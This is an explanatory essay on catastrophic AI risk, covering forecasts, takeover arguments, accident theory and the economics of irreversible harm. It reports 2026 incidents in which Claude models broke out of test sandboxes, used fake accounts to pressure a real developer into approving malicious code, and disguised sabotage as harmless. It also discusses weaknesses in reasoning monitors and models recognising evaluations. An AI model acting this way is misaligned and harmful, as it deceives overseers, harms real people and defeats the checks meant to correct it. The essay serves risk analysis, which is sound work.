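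Christiano expects roughly this pattern if progress is fast, with the basic problem occurring inside one laboratory instead of across a whole society. In both accounts the systems behave well until people can no longer stop them.

AI Futures Project has since changed its forecast dates several times. Even at publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028, a year later than the story. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. Newspapers reported this as a delay to the end of the world, and the group complained of substantial errors in the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In February 2026 two of the story's authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. An update that April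 moved the forecast dates earlier again, and a later update moved them slightly earlier still.

In the story, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research by half in early 2026 and triples its speed by January 2027. For comparison with a real laboratory, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but METR's estimate for late 2026 falls within the story's range.

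All these revisions are about when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve. They have little bearing on whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers, which the bad ending depends on. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the story, recalls giving the AI's particular goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because exact goals are so hard to predict. Any story this detailed is unlikely to come true as written, so it makes more sense to judge its steps separately.

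### Could training produce the intended goals?

Carlsmith thinks premise 3 is more likely false than true. If developers select strongly against every visible attempt to gain power, they may remove most of the tendency to seek it. A model that hides its aims must have goals that extend past training, predict that deployment will serve them, and avoid detection by people looking for this behaviour. Developers also have ordinary reasons for caution, including lawsuits, regulators and angry customers.

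Developers may deploy a misaligned system even if it hasn't deceived them. The system may be very profitable, they may overestimate their ability to control it, or they may fear that a less careful competitor will deploy one first. Carlsmith expects caution to vary widely between developers and is pessimistic about international coordination, which is why he gives premise 4 a 65% probability if the first three are true.

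Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a developer's case for the more hopeful view. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It draws on the company's experience with earlier models and with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment. But it concedes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case experience with earlier models would be a poor guide.

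### Rival systems and slow factories

Many companies and states will have powerful AI, and their systems will have different goals. If one system tried to take over, the others might resist it, and people could use the ones they trusted to guard against the rest.

How well this works depends on how independent the systems are, since copies of one model share its flaws. Carlsmith adds that copies may coordinate much better than groups of people, and that even systems with fairly different objectives might cooperate against humans. If safer systems perform worse, people who rely on them for defence will be at a disadvantage. Even a stable balance among AI systems might leave people with no power. Carlsmith considers arrangements in which humans share power with misaligned systems, but thinks the situation would probably be dire by then.

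Developers already use one AI agent to review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's testing indicates that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In a separate study, AISI examined cases in which models continued sabotage already under way. In 65% of these cases, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. A monitor that could read the reasoning might catch this, but a user who saw only the final answer would not.

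Another objection is that taking over the physical world takes time. A system would need factories, laboratories and power stations, and some experiments cannot be sped up by greater intelligence. Carlsmith accepts that developing new technology could take a misaligned system a lot of time and resources. But the system could pay, persuade or threaten people into doing the physical work, and might gain much of its power peacefully by selling people things they wanted. Even in *AI 2027*, more than two years pass between the decision to keep using Agent-4 and the attack.

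The objection that a takeover would be slow is strong against stories in which a laboratory's model conquers the world within days, but much weaker against Christiano's scenario, where people themselves have already automated the factories and armies. Carlsmith also mentions a system that has made so many copies of itself that removing them all would require something as extreme as shutting down the internet.

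Carlsmith expects people to contain many failures, including some harmful ones, and to respond with product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. Other researchers doubt that society will get enough chances to correct course this way and argue that safety has to work on the first try. Evidence from today's systems cannot settle the disagreement, because they do not yet have the power that premise 5 assumes.

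### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, and ran without the public version's safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

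AISI then repeated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

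This is serious evidence of misalignment, because the model deceived an outsider and ignored limits that it could describe correctly. But it was pursuing the task AISI had given it, rather than gathering influence and waiting for a chance to use it. Claude models were also pursuing assigned tasks in four other incidents, when they broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests after being told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models reckless but found no attempt at concealment.

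Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This suggests such behaviour is rare in Anthropic's own tests and training, though Claude might share the blind spots of the models it reviewed, since they are from the same family.

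The incidents led Anthropic to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on a test that placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, an independent commentator who often criticizes Anthropic, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating.

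A fall from 39% to 3.1% within months is good evidence that developers can train bad behaviour away, but much weaker evidence if the newer model had only become better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the better behaviour of newer models.

### What a good test result is worth

According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), one precondition for dangerous power-seeking is that some AI systems know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can now measure something close to this. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an Anthropic figure of about 29% for the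 earlier Mythos Preview, but the tests were different, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings during an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The score was high enough to link the awareness to a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

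A test tells a developer almost nothing if dangerous models nearly always recognise it and behave well in response. As a simplified example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 models are safe and always pass the test, while the other 100 are dangerous. If none of the dangerous models suspects a test, 90 fail and 10 pass, so a model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test. But if they recognise the test 96% of the time and behave perfectly whenever they do, about 96 of the 100 pass, and a model that passes still has a 9.7% chance of being dangerous.

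These assumptions are deliberately harsh. A safe model may suspect tests just as often as a dangerous one without behaving any differently, and under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should act as if the consequences may be real. Repeated testing can also help. If a dangerous model failed to recognise 4% of tests, spread at random, a hundred tests would catch it about 97% of the time. But the unrecognised tests may well not be spread at random. They could mostly be ones in which even a dangerous model would have nothing to gain by misbehaving.

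Bad test results remain more informative than good ones when a model thinks it is in a simulation. A model that misbehaves because it thinks no real person will be hurt may be less dangerous than one that knows people could be, but its belief can be wrong. The developer who received those messages from fake accounts was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

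The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to rely less on testing before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. This would reveal models that behave well only in tests. It would be less effective against the systems Christiano describes, which would also behave well in everyday use as long as people could still shut them down. To detect those systems in advance, researchers would have to identify a model's aims from its internal workings. The audit behind the 43% figure is an early attempt at something similar.

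## Accidents, misjudgement and failing institutions

Detecting hidden aims would not prevent every severe failure. Accident researchers have long studied disasters in which nobody intended harm and most of the equipment worked. Some writers on AI now expect a catastrophe of that kind.

### Accidents that the design makes inevitable

The American sociologist Charles Perrow opens *Normal Accidents* (1984) with someone trying to get to a job interview. A coffee pot cracks on the stove, and the person, now running late, locks the door with the keys inside. The spare key is with a friend, and the neighbour's car won't start. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, so everyone wants a taxi and none is free. Each problem is trivial and has a backup, but the dispute removes two of the backups, the bus and the taxi, at once.

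Perrow argues that some technologies fail in this way because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact through connections that operators cannot see or did not plan for. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack for stopping or trying something else. Engineers can mostly foresee how a dam might fail, because it is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department rarely stops the others. In a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because the design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

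Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds connections. Management is also difficult. Tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so it calls for central command and fixed procedures, but complexity calls for people on the spot to use their own judgement. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both, and thought society should abandon the technologies whose accidents it could not bear.

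Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that did seem to manage both, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations without asking permission. Several people watch for the same danger, crews train constantly, and officers may praise a sailor who reports a mistake.

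These crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment they know well. AI developers replace their main products every few months and do not fully understand how those products work, so their experience goes out of date much faster. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using the record of US nuclear weapons, found many close calls, and judged that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. But Perrow's theory is hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and after an accident an investigator can describe almost any system as complex.

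### The reversed reward at OpenAI

A small accident at OpenAI involved the kind of interaction Perrow describes, and the remedy was similar to practice on aircraft carriers. The company was training a language model to continue text in ways that people would rate highly. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the training also penalised text that strayed too far from what the original model would have written, which kept the output readable. The score was roughly r − βK, where r is the predicted human rating, K measures how far the text has strayed, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

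A bug then reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would have changed the score to −r + βK, which favours straying as well as bad ratings and normally produces obvious gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which cancelled the first reversal for that term. The score became −r − βK, so training favoured fluent text that people would rate badly. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that, even when the opening was innocent.

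The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run that was going wrong, much as workers in Toyota's factories can pull the Andon cord to stop the production line. The accident did little damage because a laboratory can discard a failed model.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures disrupted email, banking and air travel. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives a separate cause for most of them. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments, and Apple blamed an internal update for interruptions to its App Store. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the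 United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Unrelated failures sometimes happen close together by chance, but several of these began with a change to a system that had been working.

The National Security Agency (NSA) lost a classified network on 17 November, in an outage indirectly linked to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance, so his remarks are the only evidence for the link.

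The pressure behind that explanation is real. On the day of the NSA outage, US authorities urged organisations to install a fix for Java, another widely used language, after a start-up found a bug with AI's help. Google reports that attackers use language models to analyse such fixes and learn which flaws they repair. They can then easily target machines without the fix, so administrators have less time to test it before they install it. In Perrow's terms, AI is tightening the coupling because it is good at finding flaws.

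### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both confuse safety with reliability. Reliable parts can still make up an unsafe system. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut down the engines, even though neither the sensors nor the software had broken.

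Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, keeps a process within safe limits by giving instructions and receiving feedback. The controller relies on a "process model" of how the process works and what state it is in. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, for example because the limits are wrong, an instruction comes too late, feedback is missing or the process model is out of date. Managers control engineers and regulators control companies in much the same way, so an investigation can cover the whole organisation.

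Control can also weaken over time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes Leveson's view that organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, until an event exposes several weaknesses at once. Investigators then tend to fix whatever set off the accident, when they should ask why the organisation had let its controls decay.

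Barrett and colleagues studied how people might lose control of systems that contain AI. They chose one simple arrangement, in which people oversee an AI-based system already in operation, because they considered it fundamental. They left out groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and the regulators above the overseers. They listed ways this arrangement could fail and, rather than collecting real accidents, applied the list to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats. The overseers could leave a faulty agent in service, update it unnecessarily, withdraw it too late, or return it to service too soon.

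The case produced 13 scenarios, six of which start with the overseers or their procedures. For example, staff depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its errors, or they take so long to install an update that suspects have changed their code words. In the other seven, the agent departs from its instructions, sometimes deceptively. But in two of these, the agent understands the task better than its overseers. In one, it has found patterns that predict attacks better than the overseers' keywords, and the overseers increase the danger by forcing it to go back to the keywords.

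Barrett and colleagues report that the method was easy to apply and that many entries on their list fitted the case. This is weak support for the method, because they wrote both the list and the case and did not compare the method with any other. The list may help an organisation decide where to look for problems, but it does not show how common each problem is.

### The school in Minab

One example of such a failure is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. At least one American missile hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, killing about 120 children.

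The building had once belonged to a military base. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target in its data. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's computer systems did not share information. Sources told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's own targeting platform.

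How far AI contributed is in dispute. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the US military's use of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar, satellite images and other data into a single picture of the battlefield and proposed ways to strike each target. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officers and other sources blamed human analysts. The compound was probably on a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti points out that an AI check of the satellite images, or a simple internet search, might have found the school.

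Reports in September were less favourable to the software. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* traces this account to Bloomberg. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). As of July, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings (AP, 2026), so outsiders have had to rely on leaks.

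These accounts are compatible. People had left the wrong label in the data, and the speed of the campaign made it less likely that anyone would correct it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If one person needed an hour to recheck a target, 1,000 targets would occupy 125 people for an eight-hour day. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. In STAMP's terms, the commanders' picture was out of date and the feedback that could have corrected it never reached them. The school would still have been on the target list without Maven, though the campaign might have been slower.

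### Everyone behaves plausibly

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research used to expect AI to go wrong roughly as Christiano described. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he says he now expects something messier, in which no single mistake or villain explains the outcome. This is his median scenario for a catastrophe, and he thinks AI development could also go very well.

In the story, developers learn to align AI well enough for it to be extremely useful, but not well enough to be confident about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The systems regularly make mistakes, and some try to deceive their users. Developers catch most of these cases and carry on. When asked why, they say, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding." At each stage the benefits outweigh the harm, and the safeguards look good enough to justify releasing the next model.

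AI then goes from transforming the economy to superintelligence within six months to three years. At least three companies are less than six months apart, so none has time to spare. Five dangers become serious at almost the same time: war between states, deliberate misuse (such as an engineered pandemic), a company seizing power, a country seizing power, and an AI system that nobody controls. Politicians have no emergency plan, and it is unclear whether the companies or the military are in charge. Everyone can blame someone else for their own choices, with excuses such as "my hands were bound because the other country was racing". Eventually one of the dangers becomes an irreversible catastrophe.

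Hobbhahn admits that this is unsatisfying because it doesn't show which danger to work on first. It is also hard to prove wrong, since almost any disaster could fit it. His historical comparisons are the Cold War and the start of the First World War. Frightened rivals avoided nuclear war in the first case but stumbled into catastrophe in the second, so tension alone does not determine the outcome. One reader suggested setting up emergency response teams in advance, which would be useful whichever danger came first.

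### A moderately capable AI and a poor response

Ihor Kendiukhov thinks that most stories about AI takeover, in which a brilliant machine tries to defeat a reasonably competent civilisation, overstate humanity's competence. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he considers whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that responds badly to new technology.

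Kendiukhov imagines AI systems that are slightly better than people at the relevant kinds of science but cannot improve themselves rapidly. They work with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus. The project is slow, needs many experiments, and is partly described on public blogs. The people who worry about it have no power, while those with power are busy, think the alarm is exaggerated, or are taking part. Elsewhere, a ministry orders a laboratory to switch off its safety filters, and companies skip alignment techniques that would raise their costs by 2%.

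Kendiukhov's evidence is a list of incidents, including the reversed reward at OpenAI. In another, a director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her email, and it began deleting messages. Her attempts to stop it failed until she ran to her computer. These incidents show that experts make elementary mistakes, but Kendiukhov chose them because they are embarrassing, and they did limited harm. They are weak evidence of how governments would act if an AI project had started killing people.

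A reader raised a stronger objection. If AI cannot improve itself into superintelligence, a disaster that kills everyone becomes much less likely. AI research also depends on chip factories, laboratories, a usable internet and much else, and many disasters would wreck some of these but leave survivors. In the reader's example, AI systems become good at hacking and fraud but bad at writing secure code. The internet fills with scams and faulty software, people go back to paper, and large-scale AI development mostly stops. That would be a terrible failure, but it could also prevent a worse one.

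Kendiukhov partly concedes the point by allowing that a full takeover may require an AI far more capable than people. The objection is weaker for his virus example. Once someone releases a contagious disease, the number of deaths depends on the disease and the public health response, and switching off the AI that helped design it would not change that number.

### What better alignment would prevent

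Better-aligned AI systems might refuse to take part in Kendiukhov's virus project, although people could still attempt it without them. But alignment techniques only help if somebody pays for them and leaves them switched on. Another reader of his post observed that optimists often say people could solve alignment with a particular method, and that pessimists may agree but doubt that the organisations involved would be competent enough to use it.

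Better alignment techniques would not have prevented OpenAI's accident. Learning from human ratings is an alignment technique, and it worked, but the bug pointed it in the wrong direction. A more powerful technique with the same bug would have produced worse text. Better testing could have caught the error, and a way for raters to stop the run could have limited the damage. If Clayton's explanation is right, alignment would not have helped with the NSA's outage either, because the AI that found the PHP flaws was doing what its users wanted.

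Whether a better-aligned system would have helped at Minab depends on what alignment means. A system that only follows instructions would have processed the school like any other entry on the list, while one that took account of its users' wider intentions might have checked the entry against public information and warned them. But if CNN's sources are right, officials were already ignoring warnings from the targeting platform, and a better-aligned system would only have sent them another.

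In Hobbhahn's scenario, perfect alignment would remove the danger of an AI system that nobody controls. The other four dangers come from what people choose to do with AI, and some could get worse. A company or government that wanted to seize power would find it easier with systems that reliably obeyed their owner.

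## Why irreversible harm changes the decision

Someone usually has to decide whether to deploy an AI system before anyone knows how it will turn out, whether the danger is misalignment, a software bug or a government that wants too much power. The ordinary method is to multiply each possible loss by its probability, subtract the total from the expected benefits, and deploy if the result is positive. Two papers from 1974 showed that this method can lead to the wrong decision when one of the options can't be undone.

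### The argument and its origins

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some failures of advanced AI could never be undone.
2. Over time, people will learn more about how likely those failures are.
3. Waiting keeps the choice open. A developer can release next year a system that it held back this year, but nobody can take back a permanent failure.
4. Caution is therefore worth more than the expected losses alone suggest.

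In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. People can still develop a preserved area after learning more about its value, but they cannot restore the wilderness once it has been developed. The ability to act on what they learn makes preservation worth more than the expected value of the wilderness alone. Economists call this extra value "quasi-option value", or often just option value.

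Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who see no difference between a guaranteed 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20. The result depends only on useful information arriving too late to change the decision.

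Both results cover simple cases, such as all-or-nothing decisions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. AI deployment is often a matter of degree, so the theory supports caution as a starting point that the details of a case can overturn.

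### A worked example

Suppose an AI system yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. It has a 2% chance of being unsafe, in which case it yields nothing and causes a permanent loss of 600. The developer can deploy it now or wait one period for tests that will show for certain whether it is safe.

Deploying now brings a 98% chance of gaining 20 and a 2% chance of losing 600, so its expected value is 19.6 − 12 = 7.6. The ordinary method would recommend deploying because this is above zero. But a developer who waits gives up the first period's benefit and avoids the loss altogether. Waiting brings a 98% chance of gaining 10, so its expected value is 9.8.

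If people could reverse the harm at a cost of 50, deploying now would be worth 19.6 − 1 = 18.6, and waiting would lose almost half of that. If the loss is permanent but the developer learns nothing by waiting, the risk after one period is still 2% and only one period of benefits remains, so deploying then would be worth 9.8 − 12 = −2.2. The developer would do better never to deploy, which is worth 0.

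| | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of 600, and waiting reveals the truth | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Harm reversible at a cost of 50, and waiting reveals the truth | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| Permanent loss of 600, and waiting teaches nothing | 7.6 | 0 |

Delaying a risky decision helps only to the extent that people learn something in the meantime. If they learn nothing, they face the same risk later and have less time to enjoy the benefits if it turns out well.

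In the example, with a permanent loss of 600, deploying now is better than never deploying if the chance of harm is below about 3.2%, but better than waiting to learn the truth only if the chance is below about 1.6%. Between those two figures, a developer who ignores future learning will deploy, while one who takes it into account will wait. Both will deploy if the risk is lower, and neither will deploy yet if it is higher.

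### How people would learn

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but misses some unsafe systems. In the example, waiting for this test would be better than deploying now only if it caught more than about 82% of unsafe systems. A test that dangerous models usually recognise and pass would catch far fewer.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a whole economy that learns about a technology's risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. They note that adoption may be impossible to reverse. For example, language models might remain in secondary schools even if it becomes clear that they harm students' learning. They also doubt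 that companies will choose the right pace, because a use can be profitable for a platform and disastrous for everyone else, as with pervasive disinformation.

In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) explains that Acemoglu and Lensman assume people can discover the harms without deploying the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and thinks it is unlikely for harms such as misinformation, which depend on how people in the outside world use a system. If people learn only from use, delaying adoption delays both the benefits and the discovery of harms. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can later reverse it.

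The value of a small trial depends on whether deploying at a smaller scale also reduces the possible loss. In the example, suppose the developer deploys at a tenth of full scale in the first period, learns whether the system is safe, and deploys fully in the second period if it is. If the trial risks only a tenth of the loss, the plan is worth about 9.6, nearly as much as waiting for a perfect test. If the trial risks the full 600, the plan is worth −1.2. Bad advice from a chatbot does more harm as more people use it, so a small trial limits the damage. But a system that could copy itself out of a laboratory might do as much damage in a trial as in a full release.

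Gans's argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones, and Economic Policy presents the case for a slower rollout as an argument about non-existential risks. Some writers would go further and put resilience ahead of prevention, which makes sense only if society survives the early failures it is supposed to learn from.

Opponents of regulation also use option value. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that legislators who act early risk getting the rules wrong, so they should often wait to see where problems arise. Legislators can usually repeal a bad law, although companies and agencies that have adapted to it may resist. But if permanent harm occurs while legislators wait, a better law will come too late to prevent it.

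### Precautionary principles

International law already contains a version of this idea. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes two more specific principles.

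The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is based on option value. It holds that regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. Sunstein bases it partly on people's tendency to underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes, and partly on the difficulty of assigning catastrophes any probability.

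Both principles need a definition of "irreversible". Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in only one direction, and therefore uses two narrower meanings. In the first, a harm is irreversible if it removes options that people might later want, which justifies spending more on precautions. In the second, a harm is irreversible if it destroys something that nothing else can replace, such as a species. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. The second sense doesn't determine how much regulators should spend, but it gives them a reason not to treat an irreplaceable loss as if money could make up for it.

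Caution can also do irreversible harm. If an AI system could have designed a vaccine, delaying the system could cause deaths that the vaccine would have prevented. Sunstein notes that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem and that regulation may itself cause them. Regulators therefore can't decide based on irreversibility alone, and also have to compare how many later choices each option would rule out. A year's delay normally rules out far fewer than extinction, which ends them all.

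Delay may also fail to prevent the harm. *Radical Optionality* warns that very strict rules could push AI development into countries with less oversight. In the worked example, if a careful developer waits while a careless rival deploys the same system, the careful developer gives up the benefits and still suffers the loss of 600. Waiting keeps the choice open only when there is a single decision-maker, or when several wait together.

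### When nobody knows the probability

The 2% in the example is invented, and real estimates are not much firmer, as Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40% shows. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, also by Sunstein, discusses cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such uncertainty from ordinary risk, and Sunstein thinks AI may raise problems of this kind.

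The maximin rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs no probabilities. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues for applying the rule to AI. On this view, regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is justified even before anyone can quantify the regulation's costs and benefits.

Maximin ignores probability, so it is too blunt to rely on alone. In the example, the worst result of deploying now is a loss of 600 and the worst result of waiting for the test is 0, so the rule favours waiting, even if the chance of harm is one in a trillion. Withholding AI also has a worst case, perhaps a pandemic that AI could have stopped, so people who apply the rule to both options may choose the one whose disaster they have imagined less vividly. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) advises regulators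 to examine the worst cases of both releasing a system and not releasing it. If the probability of catastrophe is unknown, it recommends stepping in when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, but regulators must still judge when that is.

A more useful approach is to compare the possible mistakes across a range of probabilities. Suppose some experts put the chance of harm in the worked example at 0.1% and others at 20%. If the lower figure is right, a developer who waits gives up about 9.4. If the higher figure is right, a developer who deploys now ends up about 112 worse off than one who waits. Someone who doesn't know which experts to believe still has a good reason to wait, provided that waiting will reveal the truth. People can accept this reasoning without agreeing on a probability, as long as they agree that 20% is a serious possibility.

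### Fat tails

A wide range of estimates can matter more than their average. The economist Martin Weitzman (2008) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that a decision-maker who doesn't know how a system works should consider extreme outcomes much more likely than a single best estimate suggests.

People with little data should assign more probability to extreme outcomes. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve. If people know its average and spread, the chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate both from only four observations, the chance of an outcome at least five estimated standard deviations above their estimated average is about one in a hundred. The chance is higher because of their uncertainty, mainly because the true spread may be much larger than they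 estimated. A distribution has a "fat tail" when probability falls this slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

Such a tail can dominate the expected loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, they would add 1, then 0.1, then 0.01, and so on, for a total of only about 1.1.

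Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with a standard assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer someone is. If the harm of each further loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and nobody can bound the damage, the expected loss is infinite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down because it seems to imply that society should pay almost any price to reduce the risk.

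William Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. If the tail is thinner, or if the loss from even the worst outcome is finite, the expected loss is finite and the usual tools work again. This is a serious limitation for AI policy, because many economic models treat human extinction as a very large but finite loss. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) said he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the mathematical details. One of those ideas that survives Nordhaus's criticism is that when nobody knows how bad the worst case is, the answer may depend heavily on where an analyst cuts off the tail. The analyst should therefore at least show how the answer changes when the cut-off moves.

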